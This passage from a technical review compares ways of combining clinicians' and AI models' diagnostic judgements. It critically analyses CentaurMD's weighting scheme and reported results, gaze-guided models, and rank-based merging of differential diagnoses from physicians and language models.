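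*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* describes an early method by Madras and colleagues that penalises unequal false-positive and false-negative rates between groups during training. This method needs each patient's group even after training, while the paper's own system, PecMan, needs it only during training. PecMan trains a separate classifier for each group, giving extra weight to groups whose errors differ most from the average. A gate then uses the image to weight these classifiers and the clinician. The paper reports that PecMan balances accuracy, equality between groups and clinician workload better than methods that handle fairness and deferral separately. *Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer* treats these aims and safety as goals to balance against each other.

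As a simpler check, a hospital can compare deferral rates and final error rates between groups. Equal deferral rates aren't enough, since cases from a group for which the model works badly should go to a clinician more often.

### What deferral gives up compared with fusion

Deferral discards one judge's answer, but for a single yes-or-no label it can do as well as fusion. If fusion's yes-or-no result depends on the clinician's answer, it matches that answer; otherwise, it matches the model's. Given the same probabilities, and if clinician time is treated as free, the ideal deferral rule picks the same judge. In the example, both methods follow the radiologist on fracture, pneumothorax and nodule, and the model on opacity.

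Fusion outperforms deferral when the clinician gives more than a yes or no. Suppose the radiologist also reports their confidence about opacity, and a confident "no" occurs in 3% of patients with an opacity and 60% of those without. A confident "no" is then strong evidence, lowering the model's probability of opacity from 0.87 to 0.25. An unsure "no" occurs in 14% and 30% of these groups, respectively, and lowers it only to 0.76. Fusion can therefore follow the radiologist when they are confident and the model when they aren't. Its expected error is 8%, compared with 13% for the model and 16% for the radiologist. A deferral rule has to choose between the two before the radiologist reports their confidence, so its lowest possible expected error is 13%.

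Fusion also produces a probability, which helps in deciding whether a patient needs a CT scan or who should get one first. Deferral mixes the model's probabilities with the clinician's yes-or-no answers. When Mou and colleagues computed the AUROC, they counted a radiologist's "yes" as 1, so a patient with that answer ranked above every patient the model had scored at 0.95. CentaurMD avoids this by combining the clinician's and the model's answers, weighted separately for each diagnosis.

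Deferral is most useful when clinicians' time is scarce and the model can handle many whole cases alone. Clinicians also don't have to weigh the model's opinion against their own, which is one reason delegation can work better than assistance. But once a clinician has answered, discarding the model's score saves no time. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) therefore uses deferral only to decide which cases need a human, then combines the human's and the model's judgements on those cases. It tested this on classifying galaxies and detecting the spread of breast cancer.

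## Learning a separate weighting for each diagnosis

CentaurMD, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems in May 2026, trains a network to set how much weight the clinician's and the model's answers get for each label. It is a mixture of experts in which the experts are the clinician and the model. The fused score is a weighted average of the clinician's answer, counted as 1 or 0, and the model's probability. Each label has its own threshold for turning the score into a yes or no. By contrast, Bayes' rule applies the same formula to every patient, and deferral discards one of the two answers.

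The weights depend on a table of the clinician's past mistakes, which is the same for all patients. They also depend on small gating networks, one per label, which take as input the patient's image and the answers from the clinician and the AI.

### The table of past mistakes

CentaurMD's multi-label confusion matrix has a row for each true label and a column for each reported label, plus a row for patients with no true label and a column for reports with no label. It shows how a clinician confuses one label with another, which a separate two-by-two table for each label can't do. Four labels need 25 cells, compared with 256 in a joint matrix over all label combinations.

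To fill the matrix, Zhang and colleagues first estimate a transition probability for each pair of labels:

W(i, j) = P(clinician reports j | patient has i, clinician misses i)

They fit a logistic regression, which they call a maximum entropy model, for each pair of labels i and j. Its two inputs are whether the patient has i and whether the clinician reported i. But they train it only on cases where the patient has i and the clinician missed it, so the inputs are always 1 and 0. The regression can therefore learn only the share of these cases in which the clinician reported j, and a simple count would give practically the same result.

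Each past case then adds points to the matrix under one of four rules. The table shows the paper's numerical examples, with the four chest X-ray labels in place of its numbered classes.

| Case | Patient has | Clinician reports | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | fracture, pneumothorax | the same two | 2 to each of the two diagonal cells |
| Missed finding | all four | all but fracture | 1 to each of three diagonal cells; in the fracture row, 0.36 to pneumothorax, 0.29 to opacity and 0.36 to nodule |
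| False alarm | pneumothorax, opacity | both, plus fracture | 1.33 to each of two diagonal cells; in the fracture column, 1.11 to the pneumothorax row and 0.22 to the opacity row |
| Both errors | any | any | same rule as for a missed finding; the false alarm doesn't count |

The values 0.36, 0.29 and 0.36 come from splitting one point in proportion to the transition probabilities 0.05, 0.04 and 0.05. For the false alarm, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.03, so the pneumothorax row gets 1.33 × 0.15 / 0.18 = 1.11. The printed formula for this case divides by 1.33 instead of multiplying, so anyone implementing the method should follow the example. Dividing each row by its total then turns the points into proportions.

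In the example of a missed finding, the radiologist was right about three findings and overlooked a fourth. But the matrix records the fracture as mistaken for a pneumothorax, an opacity or a nodule, all of which the patient had. The same cells also hold true confusions, such as a nodule that the radiologist reported as an opacity, and the matrix does not separate these from missed findings.

This matters for reading the matrix that Zhang and colleagues publish for chest X-rays:

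| True label | Fracture reported | Pneumothorax reported | Opacity reported | Nodule or mass reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Nodule or mass | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

Opacities are so common in this collection that the opacity column makes it look as if radiologists often mistake other findings for them. *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2022) gives their share as 49.5%. If radiologists find 83% of them, they correctly report an opacity in about 41% of all patients. They miss 58% of fractures, and if they report an opacity in 41% of those cases too, about 24% of fractures would end up in the opacity column even if nobody confused the two. The published figure is 23%. The same rough calculation gives 16% for nodules,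 against a published 17%. Pneumothorax is the only finding with a large gap, at 12% against a published 19%. Real confusion could explain the gap, but patients with a pneumothorax may just have more opacities.

False alarms also affect unexpected entries in the matrix. In the example, the false report of a fracture lowers the diagonal values for pneumothorax and opacity, which the radiologist got right, and leaves the fracture row unchanged.

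Zhang and colleagues compare the diagonal with plain sensitivity and find differences of less than 0.025 on every label, with a correlation of 0.984. They present this as evidence that the matrix reflects the clinician's confidence, but it also means that the diagonal adds almost nothing to a two-by-two table. Sensitivity alone is not enough to judge how far to trust a "yes". The diagonal value for fracture is only 0.42, but with the specificity of 98% assumed earlier, the radiologists' "yes" multiplies the odds of a fracture by 21. The low value is therefore not a reason to discount both of their answers.

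### From the table to the weights

CentaurMD turns the matrix and the patient's image into weights as follows:

1. It multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, which measures how similar the rows are to each other.
2. A Transformer encoder, the type of network used in language models, converts the result into a list of numbers for each label. Its attention layers let each label's list draw on those of the other labels.
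3. A further layer turns each list into factors between 0 and 1 that scale the judges' weights.
4. The label's gating network produces one weight for the clinician and one for the model, which sum to 1.
5. The system multiplies these weights by the factors and applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each product and divides by the sum.
6. The resulting weights give the weighted average, which the system compares with the label's threshold.

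The first step loses information. In the original matrix, radiologists report an opacity for 17% of nodules and a nodule for 3% of opacities. After the multiplication, both cells contain 0.16, so the Transformer's input no longer directly shows that radiologists are more likely to mistake a nodule for an opacity than the reverse.

The Transformer also receives the same matrix for every patient, so once training ends, its output is a fixed set of weights, at most eight for four labels and two judges. A hospital could store these weights and delete the Transformer, or learn the weights directly without one. A Transformer could be useful if it were trained on the matrices of many clinicians and learned how the weights should depend on them, which might let it handle a new radiologist without retraining. But Zhang and colleagues show only one matrix for the chest X-rays, although 22 radiologists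 annotated them.

Only the gating networks can therefore vary the weighting from one patient to the next. They can, for example, give the clinician more weight on blurry images, or treat a "yes" on fracture differently from a "no". Bayes' rule treats "yes" and "no" differently automatically, while a gate has to learn to do so from examples.

### Neither judge can be ignored

The softmax in step 5 has a consequence that the paper doesn't mention. Let a be the clinician's gate weight times its factor, and b the same product for the model. The clinician's final weight is:

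1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. The clinician's and the model's weights therefore stay between 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27 and 0.73. Even very uneven gate values have a modest effect. If the gate values are 0.9 for the clinician and 0.1 for the model, and both factors are 0.8, the final weights are 0.65 and 0.35.

In the nodule example, the radiologist says yes and the model gives 0.24. The fused score is 0.24 + 0.76 × the clinician's weight, and the formula's limits on that weight keep the score between 0.44 and 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5, the model's score can reverse the radiologist's yes only if the gate gives the model almost as much weight as the formula allows.

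The effect of the limits also depends on the threshold. A radiologist's "yes" always produces a score of at least 0.27, and a "no" produces a score of at most 0.73. The model therefore cannot overturn a "yes" if the threshold is below 0.27, or a "no" if it is above 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5, the model can overturn a "no" only if its probability is above 0.68, and a "yes" only if its probability is below 0.32.

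The limits could be useful when there is little training data, since they prevent a badly trained gate from giving a good judge almost no weight. But on a label where the clinician is guessing, the guess still gets at least 27% of the weight. Dividing a and b by their sum, instead of applying a second softmax, would remove the limits.

Adding models narrows the range of possible weights. Zhang and colleagues also combined the radiologist with three image networks, ResNet-18, VGG19 and AlexNet. With these four sources, each weight must lie between 0.17 and 0.48. A radiologist's "yes" therefore can't bring the combined score to 0.5 without some support from the networks, and even the weakest network always contributes to the score. Although VGG19 and AlexNet were less accurate than ResNet-18, adding both lowered the share of wrong label decisions by about 6%.

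### Results on three datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested CentaurMD on three collections:

- **Chest X-rays:** the National Institutes of Health collection from the previous section, this time with all four labels and 13,080 annotations.
- **ECGs:** 827 recordings from Brazil with six labels for heart rhythm and conduction disorders. Three cardiologists annotated them and agreed on the final labels.
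- **Retinal images:** 5,435 images from 500 patients with six labels. The ophthalmologists' individual answers were unavailable, so the team simulated a clinician with 90% accuracy.

The table shows Hamming loss, the percentage of label decisions that are wrong. It also shows MMR, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when there are fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

| Method | Chest, loss | Chest, MMR | ECG, loss | ECG, MMR | Retina, loss | Retina, MMR |
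|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 7.08 | 0.664 | 0.67 | 0.763 | 10.83 | 0.905 |
| Model alone | 8.30 | 0.441 | 0.93 | 0.689 | 17.11 | 0.833 |
| Bayesian (Kerrigan and colleagues) | 6.47 | 0.665 | 0.27 | 0.785 | 8.73 | 0.912 |
| HAIT | 10.62 | 0.467 | 0.67 | 0.763 | 10.83 | 0.902 |
| JSF | 11.33 | 0.312 | 0.67 | 0.763 | 15.58 | 0.859 |
| L2D-CL (deferral) | 6.84 | 0.886 | 0.64 | 0.752 | 10.40 | 0.883 |
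| CentaurMD | 6.11 | 0.717 | 0.15 | 0.807 | 8.48 | 0.920 |

CentaurMD has the lowest loss on all three datasets. The paper's headline result is a 39.14% cut in Hamming loss compared with other fusion methods. This is the average of 12 comparisons (four methods on each dataset), and most of those methods did badly. Against the Bayesian method alone, the cut is 6% on chest X-rays, 3% on retinal images and 44% on ECGs, though the ECG figure is based on very few wrong decisions.

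The reported average gain in MMR, 17.38%, depends even more on a single comparison. JSF scored only 0.312 on chest X-rays, which makes CentaurMD's 0.717 a gain of 130%. Without that comparison, the average gain is about 7%. On the same X-rays, the deferral method L2D-CL had an MMR of 0.886, much higher than CentaurMD's. A hospital that cares more about missed findings than about the total number of errors might prefer L2D-CL for chest X-rays.

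The two weakest baselines, JSF and HAIT, were developed for other kinds of task. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi designed JSF to choose between a classifier and several people, and tested it on synthetic data and content moderation (*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, 2021). Its "labels" are the team members who could handle a case, not diseases, although Hemmer and colleagues describe it as a multi-label method. Hemmer and colleagues developed HAIT themselves and tested it on tasks with one answer per case. On the ECGs, both methods had exactly the same loss and MMR as the clinician, so they probably handed every recording to the clinician. On the chest X-rays, both did clearly worse than the radiologists alone.

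HAIT did better when its own developers tested it. On airspace opacity in the same X-ray collection, Hemmer and colleagues reported accuracies of 90.4% to 95.5% for four teams, each slightly above its best radiologist. For three of the four teams, accuracy was also higher than Liang and colleagues later reported for their newer system, CE-MoHAIT. Differences in setup could explain some of the discrepancy, but baseline results rerun by a competitor warrant caution.

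The retinal results are the least informative about real clinicians. The simulated clinician probably made mistakes at random, independently of the model. If so, the independence assumption used with Bayes' rule held by design. The simulation is still useful for varying the clinician's skill. The fused answer was better than the clinician's or the model's alone across the whole range from 80% to 90% clinician accuracy.

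Several figures for the ECGs are also hard to explain. CentaurMD and the model alone have the same AUC, 0.9753, and the same mean average precision, 0.9990. For both to match, fusion would have to leave the ranking of patients essentially unchanged, but every "yes" from the clinician raises the score substantially, so a copying error seems more likely.

Another limitation is the model, a ResNet-18 (a small network from 2016) that made more errors than the clinician on every dataset. A stronger model could gain less from a design that always gives the clinician at least 27% of the weight.

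### What each part contributes

In the ablation tests, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of CentaurMD at a time. These are the Hamming losses in percent:

| Version | Chest | ECG | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6.11 | 0.15 | 8.48 |
| Without the matrix | 7.07 | 0.97 | 10.12 |
| Conventional stacking instead of the gates | 7.31 | 2.93 | 11.04 |
| Threshold of 0.5 for every label | 82.31 | 97.07 | 36.45 |

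Removing the matrix appears to do a lot of damage. On chest X-rays, the system then performs almost exactly like the clinician alone (7.08), and on ECGs almost like the model alone (0.93), so fusion gains practically nothing. (The paper's text puts the effect on retinal images at 89.88%, but the same calculation with the figures in its table gives 16%.)

The eight constants may matter so much because removing the matrix also removed the second softmax. Without it, the gates could put all the weight on one judge. The benefit would then come from the limits on the weights rather than from the matrix's values. The retinal results fit this explanation. If the simulated clinician's errors were random, there was no pattern of confusion for the matrix to capture, yet removing it still raised the loss from 8.48% to 10.12%. One could test this by keeping the softmax and replacing the matrix with random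 numbers, or with the clinician's plain sensitivities.

The stacking result is weak evidence about the gates, because the stacking model probably failed to train properly. Stacking usually means training a simple model, such as logistic regression, on the judges' answers. Here it did worse than the clinician alone on all three datasets and scored zero on MMR for the ECGs. In the photograph experiments of Kerrigan and colleagues, logistic regression slightly outperformed Bayes' rule in some tests.

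The results with a threshold of 0.5 don't fit CentaurMD's formula. If the clinician's yes or no matches the model's answer at that threshold, any weighted average of the two gives the same answer, so the fused answer can be wrong only when the clinician or the model is wrong. The fused loss therefore can't exceed the sum of their separate losses, which is 15.4% on chest X-rays, 1.6% on ECGs and 27.9% on retinal images, provided that the model's own loss also uses a threshold of 0.5. The reported fused losses are far higher on the first two datasets and somewhat higher on the third. Either the model's scores were badly off or the software differs from the printed formula, and in either case the figures don't show how much label-specific thresholds would help another system.

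The paper omits a useful comparison with a method that uses one constant weight per label, with no matrix or gates. A builder can find such weights by trying values in steps of 0.1 on validation cases. Tran and colleagues did this to analyse their chest X-ray system, which fuses three branches of an AI model and involves no clinician. For their main results, they gave every branch a third of the weight on every label. This reached an AUROC of 0.840, against 0.827 for the better of the two image encoders alone. Since CentaurMD beat Bayes' rule by only 6% on real radiologists' answers, the gates may offer little improvement over well-chosen constants.

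### Earlier mixtures of people and models

Zhang and colleagues' claim to be the first to apply a mixture of experts to human–AI decision fusion is true only in a narrow sense. In 2017, *Predict Responsibly* described deferral as a mixture in which one expert is a human decision-maker whom training can't change. In 2022, Hemmer and colleagues built on the mixture-of-experts framework, using the same X-ray collection as CentaurMD. Their method is one of CentaurMD's baselines, and Liang and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the CentaurMD paper, credit it as the first human–AI team of this type. These systems end by choosing one judge, whereas CentaurMD keeps the weighted average in its final answer and is new in doing so with a separate gate for each diagnosis.

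Hemmer and colleagues also checked whether their gate had found real differences between judges, and in one team it clearly had. On the images assigned to the classifier, the classifier was right 97.7% of the time and the two radiologists 78.9% and 96.4%. On the images assigned to the first radiologist, the classifier was right only 31.9% of the time. But the second radiologist was almost as good as the chosen judge on every group of images, so the team reached 95.5%, compared with 95.3% for its best radiologist. A gate can only help much if the judges have different strengths and the best judge is weak on some images.

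*Preferential Mixture-of-Experts* (Pradier, Zazo and colleagues, 2021) combines a classifier with written treatment rules for HIV and depression. The method first trains an ordinary mixture and records its loss, then retrains the gate to follow the human rules as often as possible without raising the loss by more than a chosen percentage. Where no rule applies, the classifier's output is used. The gate can be a simple decision tree, so a doctor can see when the system departs from the guidelines. CentaurMD does not favour the human in this way, and its gates are harder to inspect. The preferential method seems to better suit a hospital that wants clinicians to decide unless there is a good reason otherwise.

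A chess experiment suggests that a gate doesn't have to be an expert in the subject. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired a program that imitates human players with one that learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between them. Playing alone, the programs averaged 0.40 and 0.35 points per game, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The team averaged between 0.48 and 0.50 with a strong chess engine as the manager, and 0.54 with a manager that had learned only from game results and never saw the suggested moves. A near-perfect manager with access to the opponent's strategy reached 0.80, so even the better of the first two managers missed most of the possible gain. When the paired programs were more unequal, neither of those two managers beat the stronger program. Chess also differs from diagnosis because each choice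 affects later ones, and the strong engine judged moves as if it would play the rest of the game alone.

### Clinicians who guide the model instead of voting

In other designs, the clinician gives no separate answer for each label. The system uses a record of where the clinician looked, and the model produces the diagnosis. *Domain-Expert-Guided Hybrid Mixture-of-Experts for Medical AI* (2026) describes a network for mammograms that contains two mixtures of experts. All the experts in it are parts of the network. In one mixture, the image determines which experts process it. In the other, a heat map of the clinician's gaze does, so that images with similar gaze patterns go to the same experts. A gate then combines the two:

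output = p × gaze-guided mixture + (1 − p) × image-only mixture

The gate computes p from the image and the gaze. Unlike CentaurMD's weights, p can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so the system can almost ignore a misleading gaze map.

The test used 410 mammograms from 115 patients, each labelled normal, benign or malignant. With a ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 62.9% for the plain network to 77.8% for the full system. On their own, the image-only mixture reached 70.5% and the gaze-guided one 65.0%, so about half of the gain came from adding gaze to the image-only mixture. However, the spread between test rounds was about 10 percentage points, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. A bigger problem is that the team cropped the image around the mass for patients who had one, and at random for the others. The crop may therefore have revealed part of the answer, and no hospital could crop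 a new mammogram this way before knowing whether it contains a mass.

The system also needs a gaze map for every new image, so a clinician has to look at each mammogram with an eye tracker running. This takes about as much of the clinician's time as fusion does, but the gaze map doesn't record what the clinician concluded, since someone can look at a spot for a long time and decide that it is harmless.

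A less demanding approach uses gaze data only in training. In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) blacked out the parts of training X-rays that readers hadn't looked at. Eight radiologists and residents had read the same 80 X-rays up to nine times each. The team trained seven types of network to grade the severity of lung disease and tested them on 2,897 other X-rays, with nothing blacked out. The table shows the gain in macro F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each grade and averages the results.

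| Whose gaze | Gain in macro F1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | 1.9 |
| Three residents | 5.9 |
| Five radiologists | 5.4 |
| All eight | 7.5 |

The gain from a single reader could be due to chance, while the gains from the groups were statistically significant. But eight readers supplied 5,685 blacked-out training images, against about 700 from one, so part of the difference may come from having more training data. Four of the convolutional networks gained 10 to 15 points from all eight readers' gaze, while one of the two transformers stayed the same and the other got worse. On X-rays from other sources, the groups' gaze improved the ranking of patients in one collection but made no significant difference in another.

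Other systems use more of the radiologist's work. *Eyes on the Image* (2025) describes a classifier for eight chest X-ray labels that takes the image, marked regions, the radiologist's eye movements and a transcript of their dictation. It deliberately limits how much gaze can influence the network's attention, much as the softmax limits each judge's influence in CentaurMD. But a dictation usually contains the diagnosis, so any good results from such a system may partly come from reading the diagnosis in the transcript. GazeX, the chest X-ray model in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), instead trains on radiologists' gaze paths so that it learns to inspect an image in a similar order.

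These designs can be combined with fusion, but they may make it less useful. A model that has learned to look where radiologists look could also miss the same findings. Its errors would then overlap more with theirs, so a radiologist's second opinion would add less, even if the model alone is more accurate than the one it replaces.

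## Merging lists of possible diagnoses from clinicians and language models

The methods so far need the clinician and the model to judge the same fixed set of labels, such as fracture or nodule. A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain and fever has no such set, and instead writes a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible diagnoses with the most likely first. A language model can write one too. Merging these lists takes an extra step, because the system has to recognise when different terms refer to the same disease.

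Most studies of this problem use cases with one correct diagnosis, so the entries on a list are competing explanations of the same illness. The results therefore apply only partly to multi-label diagnosis.

### How the merging works

Researchers first pooled lists from physicians alone. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* did this in 2019, with people matching the terms by hand. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* automated the matching with SNOMED CT, a large dictionary of standard medical terms. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, extended the automated method to groups that include language models. It has four steps:

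1. A program standardises each diagnosis and looks for a SNOMED CT entry with the same words. If there is none, it picks the entry closest in meaning.
2. A diagnosis gets 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.
3. The program multiplies these points by a weight that depends on the contributor's past accuracy.
4. It adds up the points for each diagnosis and sorts the diagnoses by their totals.

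The first step found an exact match for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. As a check, the team ran the closest-meaning method on diagnoses that had an exact match, and it chose the same entry 99.4% of the time. Those diagnoses were easy to match, so the check is weak evidence of how well the method handles the rest. Each diagnosis gets exactly one entry, so points for "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" would presumably go to separate entries.

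Every contributor starts with a weight of 1. After each training case, the weight of everyone who was right grows by:

(contributors − contributors who were right) / contributors

In a group of three, a member gains 2/3 for being the only one who is right, and nobody gains anything if all three are right. All physicians have the same weight because many had solved only a few cases.

### Two clinicians and one model

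Suppose two clinicians and a model consider a patient with chest pain. Each clinician has a weight of 1, and the model has a weight of 1.2.

| Place | Clinician A | Clinician B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pneumonia | heart attack | pericarditis |
| 2 | PE | lung embolism | pulmonary embolism |
| 3 | pericarditis | – | pneumonia |

The second row contains three names for the same disease, which the first step maps to one entry. The totals are:

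| Diagnosis | Clinician A | Clinician B | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Pericarditis | 0.33 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Pneumonia | 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Heart attack | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Pulmonary embolism ranks first in the merged list, although it was first on none of the individual lists. The result is sensitive to the weights, since pericarditis would rank first if the model's weight were above 1.33.

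The totals are not probabilities, which limits their use for multi-label diagnosis. A clinician who is certain that a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure must still put one of them second, where it gets half the points. Omissions are also ambiguous, because pneumonia gets zero points from Clinician B whether B rejected it or didn't think of it. A builder who wants a separate decision on each disease could use the merged list only to find candidates, then ask each judge for a yes, a no or a probability for each one.

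Each contributor has one weight for all diagnoses, so a model that diagnoses heart disease well and skin disease poorly gets the same weight for both. Zöller and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights by medical specialty, but they did not test this.

### What Zöller and colleagues found

The team used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and trainees solve cases that others have submitted, along with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from 3,669 physicians. The five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) each listed up to five diagnoses per case. Although 34% of the cases had more than one correct diagnosis, naming any of them counted as a success, so the study can't show how often a merged list would include all of a patient's diseases.

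The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was on the list. The figures for models come from an earlier version of the study, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (2024). The last two rows are upper limits calculated from the reported overlap between physicians and models.

| Group | Correct diagnosis listed |
|---|---|
| One physician | 51% |
| Weakest model (Llama 2 70B) | 45% |
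| Best model (Claude 3 Opus) | 65% |
| All five models | 72% |
| Five physicians | 78% |
| One physician and the best model | at most about 76% |
| Five physicians and the best model | at most about 85% |

Mixed groups generally did better than their human or AI members alone. Adding the best or second-best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. But five physicians without AI did better than five models.

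Merging the models' answers improved the list of diagnoses much more than the first choice. Claude 3 Opus alone put the correct diagnosis first in 48.7% of cases, compared with 48.2% for all five models together. Adding five solved examples to Claude's prompt helped more, raising its first-choice accuracy from 44.1% to 49.4%, so a builder should probably improve the prompt before paying for more models.

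*Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reports a larger gain from merging models, from an average accuracy of 59.0% for one model to 78.0% for four. However, its averages with and without GPT-4 imply that GPT-4, the best model, reached about 72% alone. Merging four models therefore gained about 6 points over GPT-4, compared with 19 over the average single model.

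Zöller and colleagues attribute the advantage of mixed groups to physicians and models making different errors. SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers are spread across many disorders while correct ones receive points from several lists. Two models agreed more often than a model and a physician did, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong.

The errors were still far from independent, which violates the assumption behind the simple Bayes' rule. Because some cases are hard for everyone, physicians listed the correct diagnosis in only 30% of the cases that the best model missed, compared with 51% of all cases. The best model missed about a third of all cases, so one physician could add the correct diagnosis in at most about 10% of all cases.

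The physician also has little influence on the order of the merged list. With one physician and one model, the weights change only when exactly one of them is right. The best model listed the correct diagnosis when the physician did not in about 25% of cases, and the reverse happened in about 10%, so training for list accuracy would give the model about 2.4 times the physician's weight. At that ratio, the physician can change only the places below the model's first choice.

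The benefit may be smaller in clinical practice than in the study, because the platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value and may include too few very common and very difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper estimate for clinical practice. The study tested no yes-or-no decisions, so it does not support the claim in the Max Planck Society's press release, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, that the advantage holds particularly for open-ended questions rather than yes-or-no ones.

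### Giving the clinicians' lists to the model

A hospital can merge clinicians' lists without a formula by showing them to a language model and letting it write the final list. *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases* (Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, 2025) tested this on 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, with five models and a group of resident physicians. When the models saw the residents' pooled lists, they ranked the correct diagnosis first more often and also included it somewhere on their lists more often. A single resident's list sometimes improved a model's performance and sometimes worsened it.

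The residents also improved after they saw the list from OpenAI's o1, the best of the five models. The study had only 35 cases and no senior doctors, so it is better evidence that pooling helps than of how much it helps.

One reason may be that a pooled list is more likely to contain the answer, which the model can then copy. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first worked alone. It then saw either an expert's list that included the correct diagnosis or a plausible list that left it out, and was told to do its own analysis.

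The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the misleading list lowered it by 5.4 points. By these averages, showing a clinician's list would raise the share overall if the list contained the correct diagnosis more than about 21% of the time. The real threshold is probably higher, because clinicians tend to miss the same hard cases as the model.

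The models also differed greatly in how much they deferred to the clinician. GPT-4o always switched when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, but it also switched 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning switched in about 27% of the first kind of case and 6% of the second. Neither model based its deference on the clinician's past accuracy.

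GPT-5 without reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of answers on its own and 65.1% when given the misleading list. Adding a statement to the prompt that the clinician was not confident closed this gap and kept the benefit of good lists.

A hospital that merges lists by formula should save the model's list before the model sees the clinician's. Lopez and colleagues also used clinicians' lists from the trial that Everett, Bunning and colleagues reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. GPT-4o's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 8.3% of runs before the model saw the clinician's list, and in 79.4% afterwards. Merging the later list with the clinician's would count much of the clinician's opinion twice.

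### Model confidence and reader expertise

Rank-based merging ignores how confident the model is in a particular case, but a study published in Radiology in August 2026 suggests that this information is useful. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers diagnose 100 chest imaging cases with advice from a language model.

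Higher model confidence and greater reader expertise were both associated with better use of the advice, which presumably means accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. The odds ratios, which measure how the odds of an outcome change as a factor increases, were 3.82 for model confidence and 2.06 for expertise. Experts were also less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54).

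A well-written explanation made readers less likely to reject correct advice (0.79) but more likely to accept wrong advice (1.71). In one case, the model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour, a rare tumour of the lung lining, for a synovial sarcoma. Its explanation was persuasive, and four of five readers accepted the wrong answer. The quality of an explanation is therefore a poor basis for giving a model more weight.

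The study used advice from GPT-5, which received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases, and from GPT-4o, which received the images themselves and was right in 27%. AuntMinnie attributes the improvement to the descriptions, but the models also differed, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The 76% also depends on the radiologists' work in describing the findings, so it isn't the accuracy of AI alone.

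According to the medical education site OC Academy, a related study had five thoracic radiologists and five residents each read 93 difficult chest cases, choose a diagnosis and describe what they saw. Gemini 3.0 Pro then ranked five diagnoses from the descriptions without seeing the images. Omnicuris, another medical education site, reports that this raised accuracy, particularly for residents. But because the model doesn't see the images, it can't detect a finding that the reader misses, such as a nodule.

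### Does the gain survive as models improve?

The gain from adding a clinician probably shrinks as models get better. In the data of Zöller and colleagues, one physician could correct the model's miss in at most about 21% of all cases for the weakest model and 10% for the best. Those models are now old. The newest models in the other tests here date from late 2025, so none of these tests repeats the rank-based merging with a model released in 2026.

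The results of Lopez and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much physicians could add to the models of late 2025. An expert list that always contained the answer raised accuracy by 44 points for Qwen3-80B-A3B-Instruct but only 9 for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning. If ordinary physicians listed the answer in 30% of the cases where it could help, as they did for the best model in the older study, they would add about 3 points to Gemini's accuracy. They might add less, because the cases a stronger model misses are likely to be harder.

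Frequent disagreement doesn't guarantee a gain either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, Claude 3.7 and physicians agreed little beyond chance on a medical journal's image quiz. But the model had the advantage in 15.4 cases for every one in which the physicians did. With a ratio like that, the weighting rule of Zöller and colleagues would give one physician almost no influence.

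A broader review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone, which is the relevant comparison when the model is more accurate than the clinician. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, Emanuel and colleagues (JAMA, August 2026) think AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physician-controlled combinations on five cognitive tasks. Their forecast covers doctors who have the final say, and a formula could still extract useful information from doctors' lists.

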